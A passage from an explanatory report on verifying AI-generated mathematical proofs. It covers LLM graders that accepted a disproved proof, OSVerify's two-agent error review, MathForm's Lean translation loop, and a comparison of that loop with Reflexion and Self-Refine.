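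More verdicts wouldn't necessarily catch such errors. All three Nemotron models gave the disproved proof full marks in all eight of their verdicts. A different way of checking may help more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which uses two agents. One breaks a proof into parts and lists every possible error. The other examines each suspected error separately and labels it not real, minor or substantial. The idea is that confirming an error is easier than finding it, so the first agent can be very suspicious without causing many false rejections.

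A computer can check a proof far more reliably if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The remaining difficulty is translating the original problem correctly, since Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement. *MathForm* (2026) uses a loop for this translation. Lean first checks that the statement is valid code, then an LLM judge checks that it means the same as the original, including its assumptions and conclusion. If either check fails, the model tries again with the error messages or the judge's comments. About 69% of the translations the system kept came from the first round, 20% from the second and 11% from the third. These shares cover only the translations it kept, so they don't show how often the loop failed.

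*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) compared a similar loop with other ways of producing formal statements. On the three datasets where there was room for improvement, a formal prover accepted the loop's output more often than the best of ten separate drafts. Reflexion, another method of repeated revision, was the strongest alternative, and its acceptance rate wasn't significantly different from the loop's on two of the three datasets. Self-Refine, which also revises repeatedly but had no feedback from the prover, had a significantly lower acceptance rate than Reflexion.
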